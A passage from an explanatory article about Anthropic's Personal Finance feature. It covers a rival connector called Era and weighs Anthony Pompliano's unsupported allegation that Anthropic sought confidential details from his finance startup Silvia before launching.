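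Era works inside AI assistants, which gives it access to the Claude users whom Anthropic's feature leaves out. It also makes Era dependent on a competitor, because Anthropic runs the directory that lists Era's connector. If Anthropic extended Personal Finance to free users or foreign banks, Era would lose some of its best selling points.

### The Silvia dispute

Anthony Pompliano, a crypto investor, has accused Anthropic of seeking sensitive details from his startup, Silvia, before launching Personal Finance. The two products overlap, since Silvia lets customers link their financial accounts and ask questions about household finances. He made the accusation on X about an hour after Anthropic's announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Pompliano Says Anthropic Sought Sensitive Details From Silvia Engineers* (2026), and attached no messages or screenshots.

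Pompliano alleges that Anthropic employees asked Silvia's engineers about its technology and future plans, in contacts going back to April. He also alleges that an Anthropic employee told Silvia a few days before the launch that Anthropic was preparing a competing product. The only public evidence for either claim is his word. He may be telling the truth, but he had a good reason to draw attention to Silvia on the day a much larger company entered its market.

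EconoTimes included no response from Anthropic in its article of 8 November, and the company doesn't appear to have replied publicly since. Its silence is weak evidence, because companies often leave accusations on social media unanswered, and one preparing a share listing has more reason than most to be careful about what it says.

If the contacts did take place, their purpose would matter a lot, because a large company might ask a startup about its technology in order to hire the engineers, buy the business or work with it. Pompliano's complaint would be serious if Silvia's staff shared confidential plans under an agreement and Anthropic used them to build its product. It would be much weaker if they discussed only features that any customer could see.

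Anthropic didn't need Silvia for the basic idea. Perplexity was linking bank accounts to its assistant in April and OpenAI followed in May, and both announced it publicly. Anthropic could still have been interested in Silvia's engineering or plans, which is what Pompliano alleges.

The two companies may also be after different customers. Silvia reports more than 20,000 investors and over $60 billion in linked assets, or about $3 million per investor. Personal Finance currently has no access to investment holdings, so someone with that much money would find it a poor replacement for Silvia.
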